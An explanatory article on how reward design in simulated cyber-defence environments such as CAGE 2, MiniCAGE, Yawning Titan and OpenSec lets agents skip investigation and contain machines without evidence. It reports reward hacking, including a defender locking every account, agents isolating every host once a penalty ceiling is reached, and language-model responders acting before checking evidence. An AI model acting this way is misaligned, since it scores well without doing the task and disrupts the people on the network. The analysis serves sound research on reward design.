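# Reward shortcuts that let agents skip investigation in simulated cyber-defence environments

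## How simulated cyber defence works, and what it means to skip investigation

Autonomous cyber defence uses software agents to monitor a computer network and respond to intrusions without waiting for a person. Researchers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The training happens in simulators because the agent's mistakes could disrupt a network people depend on.

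In a simulator, the agent can look for evidence of what an intruder has done, or it can act on the network at once, for example by wiping a machine and restoring it to a known good state. In some simulators, acting at once earns a higher reward, so an agent can score well without establishing what happened. On a real network, skipping investigation would matter because the measures that stop an intruder also interrupt the people who work there.

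### Learning from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent works step by step. At each step it picks an action and receives an observation and a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks is its policy, written π(a | s): the probability of taking action a in situation s. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the end comes either after a fixed number of steps or when some condition holds, such as a win or a loss. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that came out of a workshop with 25 specialists, define that total as a discounted sum:

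G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

Here r is the reward at each later step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, set γ to 0.99 in their network-defence experiments. At that value, a penalty 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its full size. Nothing after the end of the episode counts at all, and Hicks and colleagues warn that this biases agents towards short-term wins. Rewards also differ in when they arrive. A dense reward scores many states and actions at every step, a sparse reward comes only in a few defined states, and a terminal reward comes once, at the end, for the outcome.

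The simplest formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent sees the full state, as in chess. The defender of a network under attack sees alerts and logs but not the attacker's position, so the appropriate model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), written (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ). S is the set of true states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving to state s′, R the rewards and γ the discount factor. A POMDP adds Ω, the set of possible observations, and O(o | s, a), the probability of seeing observation o given the true state and the action.

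Investigation only makes sense in a POMDP, because an agent that saw the true state, meaning what the attacker really controls, would have nothing to look up. When the agent sees only part of the state, an action can be worth taking purely for the information it returns, provided that information can change what the agent does next. The agent also needs to remember what it has learnt, and McFadden and colleagues recommend either feeding it its last few observations or giving it a neural network with internal memory. Many researchers do neither. Of the 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 20 clearly treated a partially observable problem as fully observable, and another 20 did so to a lesser degree.

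### One step in a simulated network

CAGE Challenge 2 (CAGE 2), a public competition from 2022, is among the most widely used settings. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes it from the organisers' perspective. The network belongs to a factory and has 13 machines in three subnets, one each for user computers, enterprise servers and the operational machines that keep the plant running. A blue agent defends the network and a red agent attacks it. Red starts each episode with a foothold on one user machine, and blue can never remove that foothold. Red then tries to reach the operational server and disrupt it. The organisers supplied three scripted attackers. B-line knows the layout and heads straight for the server, Meander explores subnet by subnet, and Sleep does nothing.

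Suppose red has found an enterprise server and listed its open services, and in this step it launches an exploit. Blue chooses its action from the same starting position, so it cannot react to the exploit yet. McFadden and colleagues give the order as red first, then blue. The simulator works out the new true state, in which red has user-level access to the server, and sends blue an observation.

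*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes that observation as a row of 52 bits, four per machine. Two bits give recent activity on the machine (none, a scan or an exploit), and two give the access red appears to have. Blue can respond to the exploit no earlier than the next step.

Blue also receives its reward, which Kiely and colleagues define as follows:

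R = −0.1 × (user or operational hosts under red's full control − 1) − (servers under red's full control) − (1 if blue used Restore) − (10 if red disrupted the operational server)

The "− 1" in the first bracket leaves out the foothold that blue cannot clear. In the example, the exploit has not yet lowered blue's score, because the formula counts only machines on which red has administrator ("root") rights. Once red gains those rights on the server, blue loses a point at every step until it removes red. The best possible score for an episode is zero.

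This formula doesn't penalise investigation, but each look uses up blue's action for that step while red keeps moving. Remove, which kills red's processes, also carries no penalty, even on a clean machine. Almost every entrant in the competition scored exactly zero against the Sleep attacker, and Kiely and colleagues conclude from this that the agents recognised the absence of a threat. A score of zero does rule out needless Restores, but it doesn't show how often the agents used Remove on machines where nothing was wrong.

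### Blue's actions, sorted

Kiely and colleagues count 145 blue actions, made up of 11 kinds that can each target any of the 13 machines, plus Monitor and Sleep. Three groups of these actions matter for skipped investigation.

Monitor and Analyse are investigation actions, which return information without changing the network. Monitor sweeps the whole network, and Analyse examines one machine in depth. Remove and Restore are containment actions, which change the network to stop the attacker. Remove fails if the attacker already has administrator rights. Restore works even then, although Foley and colleagues note that a valid restoration occasionally fails. Using Restore loses the defender a point and causes some disruption. Analyse therefore helps the defender decide whether to contain the attack and, if so, whether to use Remove or Restore.

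Decoys are fake services that trap an attacker. A decoy blocks an exploit and raises an alert when the attacker touches it, but it neither inspects a machine nor undoes a compromise. Decoys can replace much of the investigation. Kiely and colleagues found that one of the strongest entrants mostly analysed machines and removed the attacker before it could escalate, while two others relied on decoys, and all three earned similar rewards. A defender that seldom uses Analyse has therefore not necessarily skipped work it needed to do.

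### What four simulators reveal unasked

How much a defender has to investigate depends on what the simulator shows it without a scan, and simulators differ widely in this. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022) introduced Yawning Titan, which reduces a network to nodes and links, with one blue and one red action per step. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), which compares reward functions, uses a configuration in which every observation contains the links, the vulnerability of each node and which nodes red has compromised. If the information about compromised nodes is complete and up to date, a scan adds nothing. Hicks and colleagues report that practitioners call such observations "magic", since no real monitoring tool could supply them.

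In CAGE 2, the defender sees a table of anomalies. According to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), the simulator compares each machine with its initial state and flags an exploit if it finds a connection to a known malicious port, or more than two connections with only one local port open. A second column, for compromise, combines these anomalies with the defender's earlier actions, which gives the agent a simple memory. The table can raise false alarms and miss real attacks. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) attributes false alarms to the green agent, which simulates an ordinary user. In *CybORG++* (2024), Emerson, Bates and colleagues report a bug that made the attacker's exploits much harder to detect on certain machines.

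Emerson and colleagues also wrote MiniCAGE, a lightweight copy of CAGE 2 that runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many simulations run in parallel. It reproduced the original's scores for six pairings of scripted attacker and defender. The observation grows by 26 values to 78, and the added values record scans and which decoys are still available. Each exploit has a 5% chance of not appearing in the next observation. The number of blue actions falls to 53. Monitor is no longer one of them, but the agent still receives the activity flags at every step.

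CAGE 4 is larger, with five blue agents guarding separate parts of a military network whose size varies from episode to episode. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the official description from a defence research partnership, Analyse takes two time steps, Remove three and Restore five. Monitor runs automatically, so each agent receives one bit for a malicious process and one for a malicious connection on every machine in its area. Green agents trigger false alerts in about 1% of their actions, and blue loses points when green agents cannot work, for instance because blue is restoring their machine.

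*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) is a simulator in which language models act as incident responders. The evidence consists of logs, alerts and emails, some of it written by the attacker to mislead, and each item has a trust tier (untrusted, corroborated or verified). The model has 15 steps by default, while the attacker moves through five stages from a phishing email to attempted data theft. The model has to call a tool to read an item, so OpenSec reveals less without investigation than the other three environments. Barnes scores the containment actions a model takes, regardless of what its final report claims, and found that frontier models often took these actions before checking the evidence.

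| Simulator | Investigation actions | Containment actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yawning Titan, as configured in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* | Scan network | Restore node | Place decoy (optional) |
| CAGE 2 | Monitor, Analyse | Remove, Restore | Eight types of decoy, Sleep |
| MiniCAGE | Analyse | Remove, Restore | One decoy action per machine, Sleep |
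| CAGE 4 | Analyse (Monitor is automatic) | Remove, Restore, block traffic | Deploy decoy, allow traffic, Sleep |
| OpenSec | Query logs, fetch email, fetch alert | Isolate host, block domain, reset user | Submit report |

The defensive actions available in Yawning Titan depend on its configuration. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) mentions isolating a node from the rest of the network, and *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) uses an action that reduces a node's vulnerability.

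### The investigation shortcut

An investigation shortcut is a policy that earns high reward by containing a machine without first gathering the evidence that would justify it. Let b be the probability that the machine is compromised, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Containment can be called justified when b is high enough that the expected harm prevented outweighs the expected harm of disturbing a clean machine. A shortcut policy contains the machine when b is low, or regardless of b. The extreme case is a blind policy, which ignores every observation and picks its actions from the step count alone.

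Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the agent requested the evidence or received it without asking. A CAGE 2 agent that sees an exploit flag and uses Remove in the next step has acted on evidence, even though it did so without running Analyse and its record of actions looks hasty. A decoy alert in CAGE 4 is stronger evidence. Green agents never use decoys, so any access to one is an unambiguous sign of red activity, and an agent that contains the threat immediately has made no mistake.

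Ordinary CAGE 4 alerts are weaker evidence of intrusion. If ten users in one area each act at every step, a false-alert rate of 1% produces about one false alert every ten steps. An agent that responds to each one with Restore makes a machine unavailable for five ticks, when a two-tick Analyse might have avoided the outage. Timing can help distinguish false alerts from real intrusions. Foley and colleagues worked out that in CAGE 2 red needs at least three actions to gain user-level access to a new machine, and that blue can see this on the fourth step. If blue takes a containment action before then, it may be responding to a scan, but not to a clear sign of intrusion.

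Agents that have learnt nothing also contain without evidence, but they score poorly, while agents that have learnt a shortcut earn rewards that look fine. A policy that chose evenly among MiniCAGE's 53 actions would pick Restore about one time in four and lose roughly 25 points on restorations alone over 100 steps. In the results of Kiely and colleagues, the entrant that did best against Meander lost fewer than 17 points in total over the same number of steps.

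### Optimal, or merely stuck

Two faults can leave a trained agent with a shortcut. In one, the shortcut is the best policy under the reward as written, so any policy that investigated would score the same or lower. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that locks every account because of a misaligned reward. This is reward hacking in the usual sense, where the agent maximises its reward without doing the intended task. Further training does not help, because the agent has already found a policy that maximises the reward.

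The other possibility is that a better policy exists that does investigate, but training failed to find it. This could plausibly happen early in training. Analyse helps only if the agent then uses the result well. An agent that has not yet learnt to do so gains nothing from Analyse and loses a step, so training discourages the action before the agent learns to use it. In that case, the reward would not be at fault. McFadden and colleagues point out that a policy can settle into a stable but sub-optimal strategy. In their MiniCAGE experiments, with 20 runs for each of four training settings, agents in two settings had not settled and were still improving after 2.5 million steps.

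Training in this family of simulators can miss much better policies. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent that won the first CAGE challenge. During training, the team added a curiosity bonus, which encourages an agent to try actions whose outcome it cannot predict. They report that the bonus improved the reward by nearly double for the defender trained against B-line, so training without it had evidently missed a much better policy. The reported scores do not show whether that better policy investigated more.

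A researcher can tell the two faults apart by keeping the reward fixed and looking for an investigating policy that beats the trained one, either by writing it by hand or by training again with more exploration. If even one such policy has a reliably higher average return, the agent was stuck. Failing to find one proves much less, because the search may have been poor. To show that a shortcut is optimal, a researcher has to solve the simulator exactly, which is feasible only for small ones, or derive the result from its rules. A stuck agent needs different training, but if the shortcut is optimal, retraining will keep producing it until someone changes the reward, the rules on actions or the scenario.

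## How a terminal reward can make investigation a losing move

A terminal reward can cause either of the two faults just described. If the reward doesn't count harm to clean machines, investigating first earns less than acting at once, so the shortcut is the best policy under that reward. If it does count that harm, investigating may earn more, but a single number at the end of an episode does little to help the agent learn this. Both problems appear in a small model of one decision.

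### One host, one decision

Suppose an alert points to a host, and an attacker controls that host with probability p. The defender can isolate the host at once, or examine it first and then decide. The reward comes at the end. It is 1 if the defender isolated a host that the attacker controlled, and −f if the defender isolated a clean one. Leaving a clean host alone earns nothing, and so does letting the attacker finish. Isolating at once therefore earns, on average:

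p − (1 − p)f

Looking first costs c, for example a deduction for each query. Assume that the look settles the question, so that the defender never isolates a clean host. The look also takes time. If the attacker is on the host, there is a probability h that the attack finishes before the defender acts, which leaves a payoff of 0. Looking first earns:

p(1 − h) − c

Looking pays only if the second amount is larger than the first, which simplifies to:

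(1 − p)f > ph + c

The left side is the penalty that investigating avoids, averaged over all alerts of this kind. The right side is the losses from attacks that succeed because of the delay, plus the penalty for investigating itself.

Suppose, with invented values, that p = 0.6, h = 0.1 and c = 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.16, and dividing by 1 − p = 0.4 gives a threshold of f = 0.4. If the penalty is below that threshold, a reward-maximising defender should isolate without looking. The last column of the table covers a rule that requires two looks before any isolation, each with the same cost and the same risk of delay.

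| Penalty f for isolating a clean host | Isolate at once | One look first | Two required looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.286 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.286 |

At f = 0.5, one look is slightly better than none (0.44 against 0.40). A second look lowers the net reward because the first has already settled the question. If two looks are required, investigating beats isolating at once only when f is above 0.785.

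The first row matters most for terminal rewards. If the reward for stopping the attacker does not depend on clean hosts, f is zero and the left-hand side of the condition disappears. Looking is then the worse choice at any value of p above zero, however doubtful the alert, as long as it carries a penalty or causes some delay. Removing the penalty does not fix this. With c = 0 and the other values unchanged, f must still exceed 0.15 for looking to be the better choice.

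A defender is sometimes right to skip investigating. At f = 0.5, looking first is the best choice only when p is between about 0.11 and 0.67. With a weaker alert, the defender does best to leave the host alone, and with a stronger one it does best to isolate at once. Skipping becomes a problem when the simulator's penalty for isolating a clean host is smaller than the real harm. Suppose isolating a clean host does as much damage as stopping an attacker does good (f = 1), but the designer sets f = 0.2. At p = 0.6, the agent isolates at once and earns 0.52 on average in the simulator. Measured by the real harm, that policy is worth 0.20, while looking first would have been worth 0.44.

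The model assumes that a look is always accurate, which favours investigation. If the look misses one compromise in ten, its value falls to 0.386 at f = 0.5, and isolating at once is again the better move. Real evidence is often less reliable than that.

A per-step reward with the same f would give the same result. CAGE 2 scores every step, yet it doesn't penalise using Remove on a clean machine. Terminal rewards probably make it easier to leave out the penalty for disruption, though. A designer who scores an episode by whether the attacker reached the target has to add outages along the way as a separate term, whereas CAGE 4's per-step reward deducts points as soon as ordinary users can't work.

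### When the total penalty has a ceiling

A large f does not help if the designer also limits the total penalty for an episode. Take a network of N hosts, each under the attacker's control with probability p, and let the reward add up over hosts. The designer caps the total penalty for mistaken isolations at F. A defender that isolates every host at once earns, on average, at least:

Np − F

A defender that examines every host first earns N times the value of one look, or N(p(1 − h) − c). Isolating everything is better whenever:

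F < N(ph + c)

Once the mistakes reach the ceiling, each further one adds no penalty, so the defender has the same incentives as if the penalty f were zero.

With the illustrative numbers, the defender gives up 0.16 in reward for each host it examines. That comes to 3.2 on a network of 20 hosts, so any ceiling below 3.2 makes isolating everything the better policy. Suppose f = 0.5 and the ceiling is 2. Isolating all 20 hosts earns at least 10 on average, while examining them first earns 8.8. Without the ceiling, isolating everything would earn 8, and examining the hosts first would be better. The calculation assumes the defender can handle all hosts at once, which most simulators do not allow, but it still shows why a fixed ceiling favours isolating everything once the network is large enough.

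A terminal score with a fixed minimum gives a defender an incentive to skip investigation, because once it has reached the minimum it can isolate the remaining hosts without lowering its score further. A cap on each penalty doesn't create this incentive if the episode's total can keep falling. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) used a cap of this kind, limiting the largest single penalty to 100 because very large rewards can slow training.

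### Why training can miss a look that would pay

Even when f is high enough for looking to pay, training tends to discourage the look until the agent has learnt to use the result. One more quantity shows how reliably the agent has to use it. Let the agent look first and always isolate a host that the attacker controls, but leave a clean host alone only a fraction q of the time. An untrained agent that ignores the result and isolates anyway has q = 0. Looking now earns:

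p(1 − h) − c − (1 − q)(1 − p)f

At f = 0.5, this comes to 0.24 + 0.2q. Isolating at once earns 0.40, so looking first earns more only when q is above 0.8. Until the agent responds correctly to at least four in five clean results, each look lowers its average reward, so training makes looking rarer. The agent then sees fewer results from which to learn the right response. A higher penalty lowers the threshold for q, to 0.4 at f = 1.

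*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem for agents that spend one episode gathering information about an unfamiliar environment and earn their score in later episodes. For example, a robot cook in a new kitchen benefits from finding the ingredients only if it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them. If the robot explores well and then cooks badly, the low score teaches it to stop exploring. Liu and colleagues expect this early in training, when the robot is still bad at both exploring and cooking.

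They avoided the problem by training the two skills on separate objectives, and reported 90% higher returns than earlier methods on their test problems. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) similarly states that exploratory actions raise the total reward only when good use of the information reliably follows, and otherwise lower it. Both works concern information carried from one episode to the next. In network defence, the result of a scan arrives within the same episode, so applying these findings to blue agents is an inference, although the reasoning carries over directly.

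A second difficulty is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. When the only reward comes at the end, the same reward can follow a useful investigative step, a pointless one or a lucky guess.

Some training algorithms make no attempt to separate them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is common in training language models, has the model try the same task several times and compares the final scores. Each attempt i receives an advantage:

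A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt gets that same advantage. Suppose four attempts at a question earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. Every token in the two correct attempts gets an advantage of +1. If one of them searched for evidence and the other guessed, training strengthens the guess as much as the search. Other algorithms estimate how much reward to expect from each situation, and could in principle credit the search separately. Liu and colleagues point out that an accurate estimate takes many episodes.

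Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of poor investigation under a final reward, though the task was question answering. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, they used GRPO to train two small language models that could query a search engine. The only reward was 1 for a final answer that exactly matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. They examined the models' behaviour on seven sets of questions and flagged three faults: answering without searching, repeating a query, and sending an invalid query.

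The 3-billion-parameter model showed at least one fault in 23.36% of its attempts. Its answers matched the reference in 19.78% of the faulty attempts and 52.04% of the others. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar gap (17.4% against 56.90%). Harder questions may cause both the faults and the wrong answers, so the gap doesn't measure the harm done by poor searching. The 23.36% figure also includes repeated and malformed queries, so it isn't the rate of skipped searches.

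Wang and colleagues then split the training into two stages. The first gave a reward of 1 if the retrieved text contained the right answer, and the second used the original reward for a correct final answer. The smaller model's share of faulty attempts fell to 6.96%, and it found the answer in the retrieved text 64.5% of the time, up from 59.5%. This supports the idea that a reward for the answer alone had taught the model to search badly. The result doesn't isolate the effect of reward timing, because the search reward also scored a whole attempt at once.

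Developers already guard against the problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, gives a research agent a positive reward only if at least two of its tool calls succeeded. The rule doesn't check whether the answer depended on those calls, so a model can still make two pointless calls and answer from memory. In the terms used above, the rule forces the agent to look but doesn't change q. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several other methods that score individual search turns, because rewards for the outcome alone are too sparse.

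### What changed when researchers varied the reward

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), whose Yawning Titan configuration was mentioned earlier, is the most thorough test of reward functions in simulated network defence. Sparse rewards often did better than dense ones, which at first sight counts against the claim that infrequent rewards impair learning.

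Bates and colleagues used Yawning Titan to simulate networks of 2 to 50 nodes arranged in a line, with one fixed entry point. Red attacked in 90% of steps, and its attacks never failed. They trained 25 agents from scratch for each reward function, network size and order of play, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. They then ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

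Bates and colleagues compared agents by counting compromised nodes, because each group had trained on a different reward and their total rewards were not comparable. Their ground-truth score for a step, where lower is better, is the number of nodes red holds partway through the step or at the end, whichever is larger. The score includes the mid-step count because red can take a node and blue can restore it within the same step, in which case the end state doesn't show the compromise.

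The table gives average scores for the version in which blue can also place decoys. In the random condition, neither side can rely on moving first, and red sometimes acts twice before blue can respond.

| Reward at each step | Red first | Blue first | Random order | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive: +1 if no node is compromised | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 | 2.69 |
| Sparse positive-negative: +1 if none, −1 if all are compromised | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
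| Sparse negative: −1 if all nodes are compromised | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 | 10.29 |
| Dense: −1 for each compromised node | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 | 6.29 |
| Complex dense: as dense, with charges for actions | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 | 6.21 |

The two rewards given for a clean network did best in all three conditions. When red moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, because red takes a node in nine out of ten steps and blue can only retake it afterwards. The reported average for the complex dense reward does not match the other figures in its row, which average 7.63, the same value as in the paper's breakdown by network size. With either value, this reward does much worse than the two best ones and better than the sparse negative reward.

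Bates and colleagues tested whether the sparse positive reward did better because it was positive. They shifted it down by one on 10-node networks, so that a clean network earned 0 and any other state earned −1. The shifted version did about as well as the original when the order of play was fixed. A dense positive reward, which gave one point for each clean node, did no better than other dense rewards. The sparse reward's advantage therefore seems to come from scoring only the state the defender wants.

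The sparse positive reward lost its advantage when there were no decoys and blue moved first. Agents trained on it averaged 5.11 compromised nodes, against 3.10 for the dense reward and 4.73 for the complex dense one. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, explains why. If blue moves first and can't block an attack in advance, the network is clean at the end of a step only when red stays idle, which happens in one step in ten. The agents therefore rarely received the reward and learnt less well, which fits the credit-assignment account. However, the 2025 study does not independently confirm the 2026 results, because its figures for 50 nodes reappear there with the sign reversed.

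The results in MiniCAGE were closer. Against the B-line attacker, the sparse positive reward led to 1.29 compromised machines on average, and the standard CAGE 2 reward to 1.41. In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse reward did worse, with 3.11 compromised machines against 2.02. These counts give no extra weight to the operational server, the machine that mattered most, which red disrupted 0.28 times per episode under the sparse reward and 0.03 times under the standard one. Agents trained on the sparse reward mostly kept red on user machines, where it does little damage, but they were worse at protecting the operational server when red got through.

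The agents trained on the standard reward also performed poorly in this comparison. They averaged −0.99 per step under the CAGE 2 scoring formula, or about −99 over an episode. In the 2023 experiments, the baseline agent of Bates and colleagues averaged −15.99 over the same number of steps against the same type of attacker. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier agent had tuned settings, a fixed rule for choosing decoys and the original simulator. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that the 2026 agents were stuck far from the best policy under the standard reward. The sparse reward's advantage in MiniCAGE may come partly from being easier to learn with default settings.

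### A sparse reward is not a terminal reward

All the rewards that Bates and colleagues tested in 2026 apply at every step, so an agent collects the sparse positive reward for as long as it keeps the network clean. With red moving first, the Yawning Titan agents earned an average of 100 points in 100 steps. When blue cleans the network by restoring a node, the reward arrives in the same step, so the agent has hardly any trouble with credit assignment, which is working out which action earned the reward.

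Under a terminal reward, the same agent would receive one number after step 100 and would have to work out which of its actions had mattered. Its success with a point per step is weak evidence of how well it would do with one final reward. Bates and colleagues attribute part of the success of sparse rewards to each episode starting with the network clean or nearly clean, so that even an untrained agent encounters the reward. They don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

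The sparse negative reward is closer to a terminal reward because its feedback is rare. The agent loses a point only when red has taken the whole network. As the agent improves, this happens less often, so the agent gets less information about how to improve further. With red moving first and decoys available, the average reward per episode was 0.0, while red still held more than nine nodes on average. These agents scored nearly perfectly on their own reward but had the worst defence in the comparison. The result is at most suggestive, though, because this penalty can recur at every step, while a terminal reward comes only at the end of an episode.

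The reward that works best in this experiment can also encourage unnecessary containment. It gives a point for a clean network and deducts nothing for needless restorations, so f is zero. With red moving first, agents trained on it restored a node in all 100 steps, including the roughly ten in which red did nothing and they could have scanned without losing anything. On a real network, each needless restoration would interrupt somebody's work, but neither the reward nor the ground-truth score includes a penalty for this.

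### Whether anyone counted the scans

An appendix to the 2026 paper lists the average number of scans in Yawning Titan. When red moved first, agents trained on four of the five rewards never scanned, and those trained on the sparse negative reward scanned 0.36 times in 100 steps. When the order was random, the highest average was 1.34. Only agents trained on the sparse negative reward with blue moving first scanned often, averaging 12.24 scans. They defended badly, so the scans may reflect poor learning more than deliberate investigation.

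The observations in this configuration already list the compromised nodes, so an agent has little reason to scan, whether its reward is sparse, dense or terminal. Near-zero scanning under almost every reward is therefore not strong evidence for the shortcut. The complex dense reward subtracted 0.5 for restoring a node and nothing for a scan, yet when red moved first, agents with this reward restored 81 times and never scanned. If the entry point is fixed, a defender may not even need the observation, a possibility discussed in the next section.

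MiniCAGE hides more from the defender, so it is a better place to look for skipped investigation. Bates and colleagues left Analyse out of their table of MiniCAGE actions to keep it short, but the actions they listed still put an upper limit on how often it was used. The last column of the table below subtracts those actions from 100 steps. The remainder covers any use of Analyse or Sleep and any action on a machine outside the listed groups.

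| Reward | Decoys | Remove | Restore | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 7.5 | 15.4 | 66.3 | 10.8 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 7.2 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 7.0 |
| Sparse negative | 15.6 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 41.5 |
| Standard CAGE 2 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 85.6 | 5.4 |

Agents trained on the standard reward used Restore in 86 steps out of 100 and Analyse in at most about five. Each Restore carried a one-point penalty, which should favour checking first. The sparse positive reward has no such penalty, yet its agents restored less often and had more steps left in which they might have analysed. These results contradict the simple prediction that penalising containment more heavily reduces it. Poor training is a likely reason, given these agents' scores. The counts also don't show how many restorations were of clean machines, or how often an exploit flag had already given the agent good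 reason to act.

In the 2023 study, Bates and colleagues tested whether rewarding the absence of an attacker would teach the agent to avoid scanning, and concluded that it did not. They added a small bonus (0.1) or a large one (1.0) to each step of CAGE 2 that would otherwise have earned zero. Scores against B-line barely changed, at −15.46 with the small bonus, −15.85 with the large one and −15.99 with none. But the paper reports only scores, not action counts, and an agent can scan less while keeping the same score. The CAGE 2 reward formula also depends on what red actually controls, so a compromise counts against the agent whether or not it scans. The agent therefore has no reason to scan less in order to collect the bonus.

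Two other results from 2023 are relevant to whether a trained agent is stuck. Changing the size of the penalties made no significant difference against B-line, but against Meander two of the three changes lowered the average score from −17.0 to below −42. One of those two changes divided every penalty by ten. That leaves the best policy unchanged, so the drop must come from the learning process. Bates and colleagues also added a curiosity bonus, which made the score slightly worse against both attackers. They suggest that the baseline had already learnt every strategy within its reach. Bugs that have since been fixed may have contributed to the large gain from curiosity in the first CAGE challenge.

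A literature search found no controlled study in network defence that trains the same agent under a terminal reward and a per-step reward and compares how often it investigates. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) counts blue actions under three reward designs, but all three attach immediate and recurring rewards to individual actions. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) compares how often different CAGE 4 agents use Analyse, Remove and Restore. Its new agents, called TERLA, use Restore more than any other action and use Analyse less in the later phases of the mission. The agents compared differ in more than their reward, so the counts can't isolate the reward's effect.

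*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) uses a terminal reward to train a security agent on recorded logins from a real network, which include a staged intrusion. The agent can query four kinds of evidence before ending the episode with a verdict on the host that raised the alert. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

This reward should favour investigation, because it also rewards the agent for recognising a clean host. In the model above, a point for correctly clearing a clean host has the same effect on the choice as a penalty of f = 1. The attacker in a recording can't advance while the agent investigates, so h is zero. For an agent inclined to call the host compromised, investigating is therefore the better choice whenever 1 − p is greater than c.

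A rule prevents the agent from giving a verdict before it has evidence from two sources, so the results don't show whether it would have investigated without that rule. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87, but they don't report how many queries the agent made or compare the reward with another. Their description of the reward is also inconsistent. They report an average return of 8.74 per episode, which a single reward of at most 1 can't produce, and elsewhere they mention a small penalty for each query.

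## How staged attacks make evidence unnecessary

A staged attack moves through a fixed order of steps. If it also always starts from the same place and follows the same timetable, a defender that has trained against it many times can predict which hosts the attacker holds at any step. Such a defender may gain nothing from investigating, even when the reward properly penalises mistaken containment.

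In the one-host model, p is the probability, before the defender looks, that the attacker controls the host. With a penalty of f = 1 for isolating a clean host, and the earlier values of 0.1 for the penalty for looking and the risk of delay, looking first is the best choice only when p is between about 0.11 and 0.82. Suppose an attack reaches a host at step 10 in 19 episodes out of 20, and never reaches it in the other. Before step 10, p is 0 and the defender should leave the host alone. From step 10 onwards, p is 0.95 and the defender should isolate the host at once. Looking is not the best choice at any step. If the attack could instead arrive at any of steps 1 to 20 with equal probability, p would rise by 0.05 per step, and looking would be the best choice from step 3 to step 16.

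The defender that isolates the host at step 10 is acting sensibly inside the simulator. But it relies on past episodes rather than on anything it has observed in the present one, so it will isolate the host whether or not the attacker has arrived.

### B-line's route, move by move

B-line, the CAGE 2 attacker that knows the network's layout, nearly keeps to this kind of timetable. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) formalise the simulator's rules using its documentation, its source code and their own experiments. They don't list B-line's moves, but their rules about which host gives access to which imply the following route if every move succeeds.

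| Red's moves | Target | Actions | What red gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User subnet | Discover hosts | A list of user hosts |
| 2–4 | One user host | Scan, exploit, escalate | The address of Enterprise0 or Enterprise1 |
| 5–7 | That enterprise server | Scan, exploit, escalate | The ability to search the enterprise subnet |
| 8 | Enterprise subnet | Discover hosts | The address of Enterprise2 |
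| 9–11 | Enterprise2 | Scan, exploit, escalate | The address of the operational server |
| 12–14 | Operational server | Scan, exploit, escalate | Administrator rights |
| 15 | Operational server | Interrupt services | Disruption of the plant |

On this route, red can't hold Enterprise2 before its tenth move or the operational server before its thirteenth. A defender that has learnt these timings can dismiss earlier alerts from those machines without checking them.

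The defender may still need an observation as well as the step count to tell which server red will attack, because two of the user hosts lead to Enterprise0 and two to Enterprise1. Failed exploits, decoys and successful containment all delay red, so the step count becomes less reliable as the episode goes on. Under Le and Stadler's rules, however, every route to the operational server passes through Enterprise2, whichever attacker is used.

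A defender could therefore protect Enterprise2 without investigating, but restoring it at every step would lose 100 points over 100 steps. Le and Stadler's agent lost only 12.82 points against B-line. Placing decoys loses no points, and a defender can do it before the red agent arrives, so decoys suit a predictable attack much better than repeated restores.

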